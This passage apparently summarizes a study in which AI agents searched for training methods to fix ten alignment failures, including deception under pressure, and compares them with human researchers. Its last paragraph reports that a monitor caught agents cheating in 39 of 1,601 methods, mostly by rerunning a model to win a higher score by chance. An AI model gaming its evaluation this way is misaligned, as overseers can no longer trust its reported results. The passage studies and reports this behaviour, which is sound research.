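A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks, so a method that improves the model on all but one benchmark still scores zero. The agents could not use benchmark data or train on answers from a stronger model. In 74% of the 1,601 methods, the training data included the target model's own output.

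For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten reported methods lowered the target model's score on IFEval, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. These methods still passed the check on general ability, which rejected a method only if the drop was too large to be explained by chance. With 200 prompts, that meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. A developer who cares about following instructions might not accept such drops.

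### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, had each published on at least one of the failures, and could spend up to eight hours on a proposal. Chen's team implemented each idea and trained the target model with it three times. On all seven failures, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents reached that point after an average of 6.4 hours.

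They don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. They add that these participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers. The agents' result was also inflated because it was the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods had scores that differed only by random error, the highest would be expected to be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The scoring was also harsh on untested ideas, since a method scored zero if it failed to improve on even one benchmark. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

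For deception, the best human proposal and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gave when asked plainly. The human proposal called for about 1,000 examples, with the target model writing every answer. New groups of agents given a human idea to start from did about as well as those that chose their own direction.

Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for the early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet's best dataset had around 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8. This is a strong result for so little data, but Sonnet had optimized for the same audit, and the early Opus had already had some alignment training.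 Tülu 3's 300,000 pairs also had to teach much more than how to avoid ten faults, so the difference in size is weak evidence of how much data a complete assistant needs.

People did much of the work that made the agents' search possible. They defined the failures, set the limits on data and computation, and decided how much loss of ability to tolerate. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. They also had to guard against cheating, which a monitor found in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent had run the same model again, hoping for a higher score by chance. The agents could improve only what people could measure, and Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures may have no benchmark.
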